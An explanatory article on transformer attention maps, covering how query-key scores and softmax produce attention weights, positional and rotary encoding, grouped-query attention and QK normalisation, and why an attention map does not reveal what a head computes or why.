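# Why attention weights show only part of what a transformer computes

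## What an attention map shows

An attention map is a table of numbers from inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It shows how strongly each position in a text draws on each other position during one step of the computation. In papers and software, the table usually appears as a heat map or as lines of varying thickness between words. These drawings have become the standard picture of how a transformer processes language. Each one is accurate for one component of the model on one text, but it leaves out most of what that component does.

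### One sentence through a transformer

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains attention with the sentence "The brown capybara is sleeping now". Suppose a language model is given the first five words and must predict the next one.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of open language models, describes a list of 128,000 tokens. These average just under four characters of English each, so a real model might well split "capybara" into pieces. For simplicity, we will treat each word as one token. The model then replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In the largest Llama 3 model, each vector has 16,384 numbers.

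From this point on, each position has one running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any depth, the vector at "sleeping" is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added.

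A layer has two parts. The first, attention, contains several heads that work in parallel, each copying information from some positions to others. The second, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a small neural network of an older and simpler type that processes the vector at each position separately. Only the heads carry information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which can learn at most which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". Given the capybara sentence, such a model would have to predict the next word from "sleeping" alone.

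After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix, which yields a number for every token on the list, including "now". The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are all positive and sum to 1.

### Reading one map

An attention map shows the output of a head's softmax. At each position, the head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The query belongs to the attending position and determines what counts as a match. The key belongs to the position attended to and determines which queries it matches. The value is the information the head reads from that position if it attends there.

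The head compares the query at one position with the key at every position available to it. Each comparison gives an attention score (a scaled dot product of the two vectors), which is higher when they match better. Softmax then converts the scores into attention weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages the values using those weights, passes the average through an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the query's position.

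An attention map is the table of all these weights for one head on one text. The map below shows invented weights for the five-word sentence, from a head that links verbs to their subjects. Each row is a position that attends, and each column is a position attended to.

| | The | brown | capybara | is | sleeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1.00 | | | | |
| **brown** | 0.80 | 0.20 | | | |
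| **capybara** | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | | |
| **is** | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.05 | |
| **sleeping** | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The first row has a single entry because "The" has nothing before it, and that entry is 1.00 because the weights in each row sum to 1. The rows for "brown" and "capybara" put most of their weight on "The" because neither word is a verb that this head can link to its subject. The row for "is" shows the head's main function. The value from "capybara" enters the average with a weight of 0.75, and the other three positions share the rest. The row for "sleeping" also favors "capybara", but a little less strongly.

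In models that write text from left to right, about half of an attention map is empty because each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Google's BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, attends in both directions, so its maps have no empty half.

Every row sums to 1, but the columns do not. In this example, the column for "The" has the largest total, 2.75, although the word contributes little to the sentence. Maps from real models show a similar pattern. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) examined the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on sentences from Wikipedia and found that, on average, 57 percent of attention went to the first token of the sentence, apparently as a default when no other token was relevant to the head.

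### Why maps became the usual picture

Most of what a transformer computes is hard to interpret. The entries of the residual stream have no labels, and as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. A single entry therefore has no fixed meaning. An attention weight seems to have one because it is a positive share of a fixed total and connects two positions that a reader can label with words. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, add that attention maps resemble human reading patterns, unlike the opaque internal states of earlier recurrent networks.

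Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, called attention "naturally interpretable" for this sort of reason. Their study is the best-known early attempt to read attention maps systematically. They treated each of the 144 heads in the base version of BERT as a crude grammar tool. For every word in a set of Wall Street Journal sentences, they noted which other word received the most weight from it and checked that choice against a human annotation of the grammar. Because BERT splits about 8 percent of the words into pieces, they made a map of whole words by summing the weights going to a word's pieces and averaging the weights coming from them.

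Some heads did very well on a particular grammatical relation. One linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 percent accuracy, compared with 40.0 percent for the best fixed-position rule (a rule of the form "always pick the word two places to the left"). Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3 percent accuracy, compared with 51.7 percent for the best such rule. Nobody had trained BERT on grammar, so these are real discoveries about the model. But they are also the best results out of 144 heads for each relation, and for some relations the best head hardly beat the rule. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4 percent and the rule 70.2 percent. No single head was good at grammar in general. The best one found the right word 34.5 percent of the time, compared with 26.3 percent for always choosing the next word.

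In the same year, *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, a free tool for drawing such maps for BERT and GPT-2. It extended an earlier viewer by Llion Jones and offered three views. The attention-head view draws lines between words, with thicker lines for larger weights. The model view shows every head in every layer as a grid of thumbnails, which makes it easy to spot, for example, heads that connect one sentence to another. The neuron view shows the individual entries of the query and key vectors. Vig used it to find a GPT-2 head whose attention decreased with distance and to trace the decrease to a few entries. Citing newly published criticism, Vig also warned that attention might be of limited value for explaining individual predictions.

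### Where, why and with what effect

An attention map shows where one head in one layer placed large weights. It doesn't show why the head placed them there or what difference they made.

A reader can easily mistake where a head attends for why it attends there, as happens with one head in GPT-2 small. Vig and Belinkov measured how much of each head's attention connected words with a direct grammatical link, such as a verb and its subject. Head 11 in layer 4 scored highest, at 42 percent. Its pattern also varied the least from one text to another, because it attends to the previous token whatever the words are. Neighbouring tokens in that collection of sentences have a grammatical link 42 percent of the time, which accounts for the entire score. On the capybara sentence, the head's map would show a heavy line from "capybara" to "brown", and someone who saw only that map could reasonably think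 the head finds adjectives.

Vig and Belinkov could rule that out by comparing many texts. But even when a head does respond to content, its attention weights don't show which feature of the content it responds to. The invented head above might attend to "capybara" because the word is a noun, names an animal, is the subject of the sentence or is the most recent word that fits one of these descriptions, and the row of weights would look the same.

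The effect of an attention head depends on what it copies and on whether anything later in the model uses that information. Elhage and colleagues show that where a head reads from is mathematically completely separable from what it reads there and how it writes it onward. Two heads with identical maps could both attend from "is" to "capybara" while one passes on that the subject is singular and the other that it is a rodent.

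In one of Vig's examples, GPT-2 small was given two prompts in which a doctor asks a nurse a question and the next sentence opens with either "She" or "He". The model continued as if the nurse were speaking after "She" and as if the doctor were speaking after "He". One head's attention map fit this pattern, with "She" attending strongly to "nurse" and "He" attending more to "doctor". Vig concluded that the model may encode gender bias, and the continuations alone support that. The map doesn't establish that this head was responsible for them. The same association could be in other heads or in the MLPs, and the model might have written the same words with this head switched off. Testing this requires an intervention, which means changing or removing the head's output and measuring the effect on the prediction. According to Kadem and Zheng, early work assumed, usually without saying so, that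 heavily weighted words mattered to the model's decisions.

### How many maps one model produces

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention maps for a single sentence, as does the BERT model that Clark and colleagues studied. The larger version of BERT, with 24 layers of 16 heads, produces 384. A patient reader can still look through that many, but the largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers of 128 heads and produces 16,128. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each of those maps contains about half a million weights, for a total of about eight billion. Any map in a paper is therefore a selection, and its interest depends heavily on how it was selected. The weights also change with the text. Yeh and colleagues observed that existing tools displayed one input at a time, so an analyst had to check a suspected pattern text by text. They built a tool that plots the queries and keys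 from many texts together.

Newer models make attention maps harder to count, and some lack the properties that made the maps attractive. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists 61 layers of 128 query heads for the larger model, or 7,808 maps. Most columns in those maps no longer stand for a single word. To save memory on very long texts, some layers merge every four tokens into one entry, and the others merge every 128. In the layers that merge every four, a separate set of 64 small scoring heads selects at most 1,024 entries for the main heads to attend to. Only the most recent 128 tokens also stay available individually. An extra learned term in the softmax also allows the weights in a row to sum to less than 1, even to nearly 0.

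Other developers have kept full attention in only a minority of layers. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes two open model designs, OLMo3 and Qwen3.5, in which one layer in every four uses full attention. OLMo3's remaining layers have ordinary attention maps that reach back only 4,096 tokens. Qwen3.5's remaining layers use Gated DeltaNet, which has no softmax over earlier positions. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the median share of full-attention layers among seven models from 2026 is also one in four.

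One of those seven is Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and 96 heads. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), 69 of the layers condense the preceding text into a continually updated state of fixed size, whereas the model's predecessor used softmax attention in every layer. The remaining 24 layers have one attention map per head, or 2,304 in total. The 69 layers also carry information from earlier words to later ones, but they have no such maps.

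## How queries and keys produce an attention score

A head computes each attention score from a query and a key, and both come from the residual stream. If x_i is the residual stream at the attending position i, and x_j the residual stream at the position attended to, j, the head computes:

q_i = W_Q x_i

k_j = W_K x_j

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d_head

The dot product q_i · k_j multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The number d_head is the length of the list, meaning how many entries a query or key has. Softmax then turns all the scores of position i into weights. Training sets the matrices W_Q and W_K, and after that the head applies the same two matrices at every position of every text. (Models also rescale x_i and x_j just before this step. Elhage and colleagues leave the rescaling out of their equations because, apart from a factor that varies by position,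 one can fold it into the neighbouring matrices.)

Dividing by √d_head keeps the scores in a range where softmax works well. *nGPT* (2024) explains that the dot product of unnormalised queries and keys has an expected variance of d_head. If each vector has 64 entries, a typical score without the division would be about 8 in magnitude, and softmax would give a position with a score of 8 almost 3,000 times the weight of a position with a score of 0. Dividing by √64 reduces the typical score to 1 and the ratio to 2.7.

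In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each query or key has 64. W_Q has 64 rows, and each entry of the query measures how far x_i points along the direction given by one row. x_i can therefore change in at least 704 dimensions without affecting the query. The same is true of the key, usually with a different set of directions. So most of what the model has stored at a position doesn't affect any one head's scores. Elhage and colleagues put the usual ratio of head size to residual stream size between about 1/10 and 1/100, and note that heads can easily use parts of the stream that don't overlap. GPT-2 small's ratio is 1/12, near the top of that range. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reduces 4,096 dimensions to 128, a ratio of 1/32, according to the figures in *Sensitivity-Positional Co-Localization in GQA Transformers* (2026).

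### A head that matches verbs to nouns

The smallest possible head has d_head = 1, so each query and key is a single number. Suppose the residual stream for the sentence "the cat slept" holds three features, which are directions that stand for recognisable properties, here "determiner", "noun" and "verb". Each word has its own feature at strength 1 and the other two at 0.

Let W_Q extract the "verb" feature and multiply it by 3, and let W_K extract the "noun" feature and multiply it by 1. The query at "slept" is then 3, and the keys of the three words are 0, 1 and 0. Multiplying the query by each key and dividing by √1 gives scores of 0, 3 and 0. Their exponentials are 1, 20.1 and 1, which add up to 22.1, so the weights are 0.045, 0.909 and 0.045.

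| | Query | the (key 0) | cat (key 1) | slept (key 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 0 | 1.000 | | |
| **cat** | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | |
| **slept** | 3 | 0.045 | 0.909 | 0.045 |

The query for "cat" is 0, so every score in its row is 0. Softmax then divides the weight evenly, so a weight of 0.5 in that row doesn't indicate a match.

The weight on "cat" also depends on how strong the match is and on the number and scores of the other words. If W_Q multiplied "verb" by 1, "cat" would get 0.576 of the attention from "slept". If it multiplied "verb" by 6, "cat" would get 0.995. With the original multiplier of 3 and a hundred non-matching words instead of two, "cat" would still score 3, but its weight would drop to 0.167.

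### The QK matrix

The query and key are intermediate steps, and one can remove them from the formula. Substituting their definitions into the dot product gives:

q_i · k_j = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

The ᵀ means that a matrix or vector is transposed, with its rows and columns swapped. The product in the middle, W_Qᵀ W_K, is the QK matrix. Together with the fixed division by √d_head, it determines every score the head can produce from two residual-stream vectors. For the noun-matching head, it is a three-by-three grid of zeros with a single 3 in the row for "verb" and the column for "noun". For a head in GPT-2 small, it is a 768-by-768 grid of 589,824 numbers. Real software never builds this grid, because doing so would be "horribly inefficient", according to Elhage and colleagues. It computes the short queries and keys instead.

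For analysis, though, the QK matrix has an advantage over the queries and keys, which can change without affecting any score. For example, doubling every entry of W_Q and halving every entry of W_K changes the queries and keys but leaves the scores and the QK matrix the same. In GPT-2, the same is true of any invertible linear transformation of the 64 query entries, as long as the keys are transformed to compensate. A single entry of a query therefore has no more fixed meaning than a single entry of the residual stream.

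The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is held fixed. If the vector at "slept" is the sum of a "verb" part and a "past tense" part, and the vector at "cat" is the sum of a "noun" part and an "animal" part, the score is the sum of four terms, one for each pairing. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, arrange these pairings in a table with query-side features as rows and key-side features as columns. Each entry shows how strongly one pair raises or lowers the score. The score can't respond to a combination of three features unless an earlier layer has merged two of them into one.

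The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can distinguish. The QK matrix has rank at most d_head, because queries and keys are vectors of d_head numbers. In GPT-2 small, d_head is 64, so the QK matrix is a sum of at most 64 terms, each matching one direction on the query side to one direction on the key side. The noun-matching head's QK matrix has only one such term, so its rank is 1.

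A head can still respond to more features than it has dimensions, but with some interference between them. Lee and colleagues trained single heads on an artificial task in which a head had to find which of 16 positions had the same two hidden properties as the query. They varied how many components each property had. When all the components fit into the head's dimensions, the head matched each component with itself and with little else. When there were too many, the head represented them in overlapping directions, so a component on the query side also changed the score for unrelated components on the key side. Most of these heads were still 99 percent accurate, probably because softmax gives most of the weight to the highest score, so small errors in the other scores matter little. When the properties varied continuously, the accuracy of heads with only eight dimensions dropped to around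 85 percent.

The QK matrix need not be symmetric, so the score from one word to another can differ from the score in the opposite direction. The noun-matching head, for example, scores 3 from "slept" to "cat" and 0 from "cat" to "slept". In the phrase "slept the cat", the query at "cat" would be 0, so each of the three words would get a third of the weight.

This asymmetry is useful for predicting text. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues trained, one head attends from "K" back to "Israel" and makes "nes" more likely as the next token, as in "Knesset". The properties that make "K" a good token to attend from have little to do with those that make "Israel" a good token to attend to. With a symmetric matrix, "Israel" would attend just as strongly to an earlier "K", which would not help predict the word after "Israel". Other heads attend from a fragment such as "R" back to a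 complete " Ralph" and make "alph" more likely.

### Adding position

The score described so far depends only on the contents of the two vectors. In "the dog and the cat slept", the noun-matching head would give "dog" and "cat" 0.455 each, although "cat" is next to the verb and "dog" is three words further away. A head can take distance into account only if the queries and keys include information about position.

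GPT-2 does this by learning one vector for each position and adding it to the token's vector before the first layer. In that layer, x_i is the sum of a token part and a position part, so the score again splits into four terms: token–token, token–position, position–token and position–position. The position–position term is the same for every text, so it allows a head to attend to the previous token regardless of the words. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small attends this way, using position information that remains in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe one way for a model to learn this. If the position vectors follow sine waves, moving by one position is the same as rotating the vector, and the QK matrix can contain the rotation that makes each position match the one before it.

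Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, tested how cleanly position and content separate in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The rescaling just before the attention step prevents a clean separation because it divides the token part and the position part by the length of their sum. Gibson replaced each key with an approximation that is exactly a position part plus a content part, then recomputed the attention patterns of six heads on 100 web texts. The approximation typically moved about 5 percent of the attention to different positions, so the separation in these heads is close but not exact.

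Because softmax uses exponentials, a sum of two parts in the score becomes a product in the weight. Each of Gibson's weights is a positional factor multiplied by a content factor, divided by the total for the row. The positional factors show where a head would attend if every token were the same. Gibson found that they take three shapes across the first layer. Some heads concentrate on nearby positions, some spread their attention almost evenly, and some favour recent positions, with attention declining slowly over a long stretch. These shapes depend only weakly on the current word and stay much the same as the attending position moves through the text. The content factors adjust them, for instance by giving more weight to very common words in some heads. In later layers, the residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, so the key is no longer computed from a simple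 sum of a token and a position.

### Rotary encoding

Most current models use a different method, called rotary encoding or RoPE. Nothing is added to the residual stream. Instead, the head splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head takes the dot product, only the difference between the two rotations matters. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, write this as a rotation R that depends on j − i. Put in terms of the residual stream, the dot product becomes:

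x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R(j − i) W_K x_j

The head now has a separate QK matrix for each distance, all built from the same W_Q and W_K. Each QK matrix still has rank at most d_head.

The pairs rotate at different speeds. In the original version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian. The table below shows one pair's contribution to the dot product when the query pair is (3, 0) and the key pair is (1, 0).

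| Distance in tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fastest pair** | 3.00 | 1.62 | −1.25 | −2.97 | 2.88 | 3.00 |
| **Slowest pair** | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

If a head that matches nouns stored its match in the fastest pair, it would attend to a noun six words back but give a low score to one three words back. If it used the slowest pair, the match would work at any distance within an ordinary paragraph. The fastest pair is better for picking out an exact distance.

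Barbero and colleagues looked for this division of labour in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google with 128 pairs per head. For each pair, they measured the average length of the query and key arrows on ten Shakespeare quotations. A pair with very short arrows can add very little to the score, whatever the angle. In every layer, the slow pairs had much longer arrows on average than the fast ones. The value vectors, which the model doesn't rotate, had no such pattern, so rotation is the likely cause.

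The exceptions were heads that attend by position alone. In the first layer, heads 5 and 8 made unusual use of the fast pairs. Head 5 attends from each token to itself, and head 8 attends to the previous token. Barbero and colleagues proved that rotary encoding allows a head to learn either pattern as sharply as required. The model needs only to make all keys alike and set the queries to line up with the key at the desired distance. They also proved that a head without positional encoding can't do this, since repeated tokens would have identical keys. Another head attends to an apostrophe only if it is the previous token. It apparently uses fast pairs to pick out the previous token and a band of slow pairs to attend to the start of the text when there is no apostrophe.

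These measurements are good evidence that fast pairs carry position. The evidence that slow pairs carry content is less direct, because the length of an arrow only limits what a pair can contribute. Barbero and colleagues themselves offer the idea as a conjecture. To test it, they trained two-billion-parameter models from scratch with rotation switched off for some of the pairs. If slow pairs carry content, they should work at least as well without rotation. They compared the models by perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better.

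| Rotation | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| All pairs | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Only the fastest quarter | 4.530 | 6.511 |

Switching off rotation in the slowest quarter of pairs did no harm and helped slightly on Wikipedia. But switching it off in the fastest quarter also did no harm on Wikipedia, and the differences among the three middle rows are all small. The experiment supports the idea that slow pairs don't need their rotation, though it doesn't establish much about what information they carry.

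Google has since adopted a version of this design. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the layers that attend to the whole text rotate only a quarter of the pairs, the setting in the last row of the table. The other layers attend only to nearby tokens and rotate every pair, so the model still has many heads that can use exact distances. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (Bainsla, 2026) reports that in the full-text layers of the 31-billion-parameter model, 128 of the 512 dimensions in each query and key rotate. Each score in those layers is therefore the sum of a term that depends on distance and a term that doesn't. Multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek design that stores keys in compressed form, makes a similar split between a content part and a smaller rotary part.

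Even so, the rotary term also depends on content. *LLM Biases* (2026) points out that each pair contributes a wave whose height and starting point depend on the content of the two tokens, which makes it difficult to isolate a positional factor like Gibson's. This also means that attention needn't fade with distance. Barbero and colleagues showed that such a decay, which the inventors of rotary encoding presented as one of its benefits, depends on queries and keys already pointing the same way. For random queries and keys, the average score is 0 at every distance, and for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key that matches the query best at that distance.

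The waves also repeat, so in the table of distances above, the fastest pair contributes as much at 44 tokens as at 0. Other pairs usually cancel such coincidences, but not always. In *WavePrune*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) found faint extra diagonals in the attention map of a previous-token head in the first layer of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, at distances unrelated to the previous token. They removed these by counting each pair only up to the distance at which it completes one full turn. The change raised the model's score on HELMET, a long-text benchmark, from 35.7 to 40.0, and improved four of the five models they tried. Some of the attention in an ordinary map of such a model is therefore a by-product of the encoding.

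### Heads that share keys

In GPT-2, each head has its own W_Q and W_K. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate query matrices but share one key matrix and one value matrix. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method to speed up text generation. For each new token, a model must load the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens from memory, and sharing them between heads reduces the amount to load.

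Ainslie and colleagues converted the T5 XXL model by averaging the key matrices within each group of heads, doing the same for the value matrices, and training for another 5 percent of the original training steps. With separate keys for every head, the model took 1.51 seconds per sample and averaged 47.2 on summarisation, translation and question-answering tasks. With eight groups, it took 0.28 seconds and averaged 47.1. With a single key matrix for all heads, it was only slightly faster, at 0.24 seconds, and averaged 46.6.

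Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key heads in each layer, so four query heads share each set of keys. The full-text layers of Gemma 4 31B have 32 query heads and 4 key heads. Heads in a group have different query matrices, and therefore different QK matrices, but they all read the same directions at the position attended to. One head can respond to nouns and another to names of animals only if the shared key contains both properties. The 8 key matrices in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B produce 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers from the 4,096 dimensions at a position, so at least three quarters of those dimensions can't influence whether any head in that layer attends to it. Sharing also affects experiments, because a single change to a shared key matrix alters the attention patterns of every head in the group, each through a different query matrix (*MetaSteer*, 2026).

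### Normalised queries and keys

A dot product is also the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The angle measures how well the query and key match. The lengths determine how much that match counts, as the multiplier of 3 did in the noun-matching head. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes different effects for the two lengths. A longer query magnifies all the scores in its row and usually makes the attention more concentrated. A longer key magnifies all the scores in its column, one for each position that attends to it.

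During training, these lengths can grow and make the scores so large that softmax puts nearly all the weight on one position and learning becomes unstable. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) proposed dividing each query and key by its own length before the dot product. OLMo 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 all use query-key normalisation. The usual form today divides each vector by the typical size of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned number that is the same for every token.

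With normalisation, the score is no longer bilinear. In the noun-matching head, a word with only a trace of the "verb" feature would get the same query as a full verb. The QK matrix is still useful, however. *QK-Normed MLA* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that one can absorb the learned multipliers into the matrices and write the rest of the normalisation as two positive factors, one for the query and one for the key. The key's factor can change which position has the highest score because it differs between positions, while the query's factor can't because it applies to the whole row.

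Tao and colleagues measured how much information key lengths carry. In models of 190 million parameters, they swapped the lengths of keys between different texts but kept the directions unchanged. This raised the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) by 0.188 in a model with ordinary attention and by 0.00012 in one with normalised queries and keys. Ordinary attention therefore uses the lengths, but models trained without them seem to perform about as well. At 7 billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.89 with ordinary attention and 2.90 with normalisation.

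Normalisation also changes the scaling in the score formula. If queries and keys have a length of exactly 1, the variance of their dot product is 1/d_head, so *nGPT* multiplies the dot product by √d_head instead of dividing by it as the standard formula does. According to Bainsla, the full-text layers of Gemma 4 31B do neither, so the size of the scores depends on the learned multipliers. Models also differ in what they normalise. *SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes normalising each head's query separately from normalising the queries of all heads in a layer as one long vector. Whole-layer normalisation still allows one head's query to be longer than another's and to vary in length from token to token.

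QK-Clip, an alternative from the developers of Kimi, leaves the queries and keys unnormalised, so the score remains bilinear. It scales down their weight matrices whenever the largest score exceeds a limit during training. Han and colleagues compared the two methods on models of 400 million parameters and found an average accuracy on standard tests of 46.3 percent with normalisation and 44.8 percent with QK-Clip.

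## Why the map does not reveal the queries and keys

A head's queries and keys completely determine its attention map, but different queries and keys can produce the same map. In GPT-2 small, each query and each key has 64 entries, and their dot product reduces these 128 numbers to a single score. Softmax then turns each row of scores into a row of weights. This loses one more number per row, because adding the same constant to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged.

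### Different matches with the same score

Many pairs of vectors have the same dot product. If the query stays fixed, the key can change in any direction at right angles to the query without affecting the score. If each vector has 64 entries, there are 63 independent directions of this kind.

A score also does not show which feature pairings went into it. A score of 3 could come from a verb–noun match worth 3, a verb–noun match worth 1 plus a verb–animal match worth 2, or a match worth 5 plus a mismatch worth −2. A score of 0 could mean that nothing matched or that two large terms cancelled.

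Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found such sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Their prompt mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended with a second "Aunt Mary", which the model completed with "Sue". In the heads that mattered, "Mary" features on the query side matched "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side. Independently, "name of an aunt or uncle" features on one side matched the same features on the other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed little. The heads also tended to attend to names, whatever the query. An attention map combines all these contributions into one weight per position.

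### Two heads with the same row

Suppose a second head scores tokens by position alone. Its scaled score is 3 for the token just before the attending one and 0 for every other token. The table compares its weights in the row for "slept" with those of the noun-matching head from the previous section.

| Text | Head | the | cat | quietly | slept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the cat slept** | Noun-matching | 0.045 | 0.909 | | 0.045 |
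| **the cat slept** | Previous-token | 0.045 | 0.909 | | 0.045 |
| **the cat quietly slept** | Noun-matching | 0.043 | 0.870 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| **the cat quietly slept** | Previous-token | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.870 | 0.043 |

On the three-word text, the two rows are identical, even though the heads work differently. Adding one word to the text makes the rows differ. The row for "cat" in the three-word map also distinguishes the heads, because the noun-matching head divides its weight evenly there, while the previous-token head puts 0.953 on "the".

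Even a complete map only rules out explanations that predict different weights on that text. Distinguishing the noun-matching head from one that matches verbs to animals would require a text like "the village slept", where the noun is not an animal.

Kamath and colleagues found a real case of this. In a prompt about "Aunt Sally", several heads attended from "Sally" to the word just before it. On a map, these look like previous-token heads. When the researchers broke down the attention scores, the main contribution came from "first name" features on the query side and "title preceding a name" features on the key side, which respond to words like "Aunt" and "Mr." The analysis left out the effect of position, so these heads may respond to position as well as to these features. For instance, if a text mentions several names with titles, "Sally" ought to attend to the nearest title.

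Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) turned the comparison into a general test in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. They rearrange the earlier tokens and check how the scores change. A head behaves positionally on an input if each score stays at its position, whichever token is now there, and symbolically if each score moves with its token. If "the" and "cat" trade places, the previous-token head still gives its score of 3 to the second position, while the noun-matching head gives its score of 3 to "cat" in the first.

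They proved that a head can pass both tests only if it gives all the earlier tokens the same score. More precisely, each test produces a set of changes in the scores, which are all zero if the head passes. The variance of the original scores can't exceed the sum of the two tests' average squared changes. A head that nearly passes both tests must therefore have nearly uniform attention.

To apply the idea to Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, they wrote a prompt with 256 statements of the form "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one of the names. They swapped pairs of statements and compared the average attention weights before and after. Heads in early layers tended to be positional and heads in late layers more symbolic. Symbolic behaviour predominated when the question concerned the first statement, but positional behaviour gradually took over as the question concerned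 later statements. A label such as "previous-token head" may therefore be accurate only for some inputs. Swapping text is also a rougher test than swapping keys, because after the first layer the residual stream at each position includes information from other positions, so moving a statement may slightly change its keys.

### What softmax cancels

Scores of 0, 3 and 0 give the same weights as scores of 5, 8 and 5. Adding 5 to every score multiplies each exponential and their total by e⁵, so the factor cancels when softmax divides each exponential by the total. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, also prove the converse, that if two rows of scores give the same weights, they differ by a constant. So apart from rounding, softmax removes only this constant.

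The same cancellation applies to the keys. Adding any vector v to every key adds q · v to every score in the row for query q. This constant differs from row to row but is the same for all positions within a row, so the map doesn't change.

Many models, including GPT-2, add the same learned vector, called a bias, to every key. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) shows that this key bias has no effect on the output. The query bias does have an effect, because its dot product with the key differs from one position to the next.

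The part that cancels can be large. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) measured the ratio of the average key's length to the average length of the individual keys. Over 5,000 images, the ratio was about 0.5 in a trained image model, compared with 0.07 in a model with random weights. A typical key in the trained model thus has a substantial component that is common to all the keys in the same image and does not affect the map. *WildCat* (2026), a method for computing attention faster, subtracts the average key from all the keys before it approximates the result. Yeh and colleagues also shift all the keys by the same vector, to move them closer to the queries in their display.

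Two designs weaken this cancellation. With rotary encoding, a vector added to every key after the rotation still cancels, but one added before it doesn't, because the rotation turns it by a different angle at each position. Its contribution to the score therefore varies with distance. The second design is the DeepSeek-V4 softmax, which has an extra learned term. If the score of that term were 0, scores of 0, 3 and 0 would put 0.870 on the middle position, and scores of 5, 8 and 5 would put 0.909 there. In such a model, the total of a row gives some information about how high its scores were overall.

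### What the dot product leaves open

Suppose an analyst knew every score exactly, including the constants. The queries and keys would still be undetermined, because of the compensating changes described in the previous section. These replace every query q by Mq and every key k by M⁻ᵀk, where M is any invertible matrix and M⁻ᵀ is its transposed inverse. The dot product is then:

(Mq)ᵀ (M⁻ᵀk) = qᵀ Mᵀ M⁻ᵀ k = qᵀk

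The angle between two queries can change while the scores stay the same. Suppose a head has queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a key (2, 3), so the scores before scaling are 2 and 3. Let M be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying the queries by M gives (1, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying the key by the inverse transpose of M gives (2, 1). The scores are still 2 and 3, but the angle between the queries has dropped from 90 degrees to 45. Someone who used that angle to measure how similar two words are to the head would reach different conclusions about two heads that behave identically.

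*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues on these grounds that the lengths and angles of queries and keys describe one particular set of weights, not the function the model computes. The objection doesn't apply to angles measured in the residual stream, because M acts only inside the head and leaves the stream unchanged.

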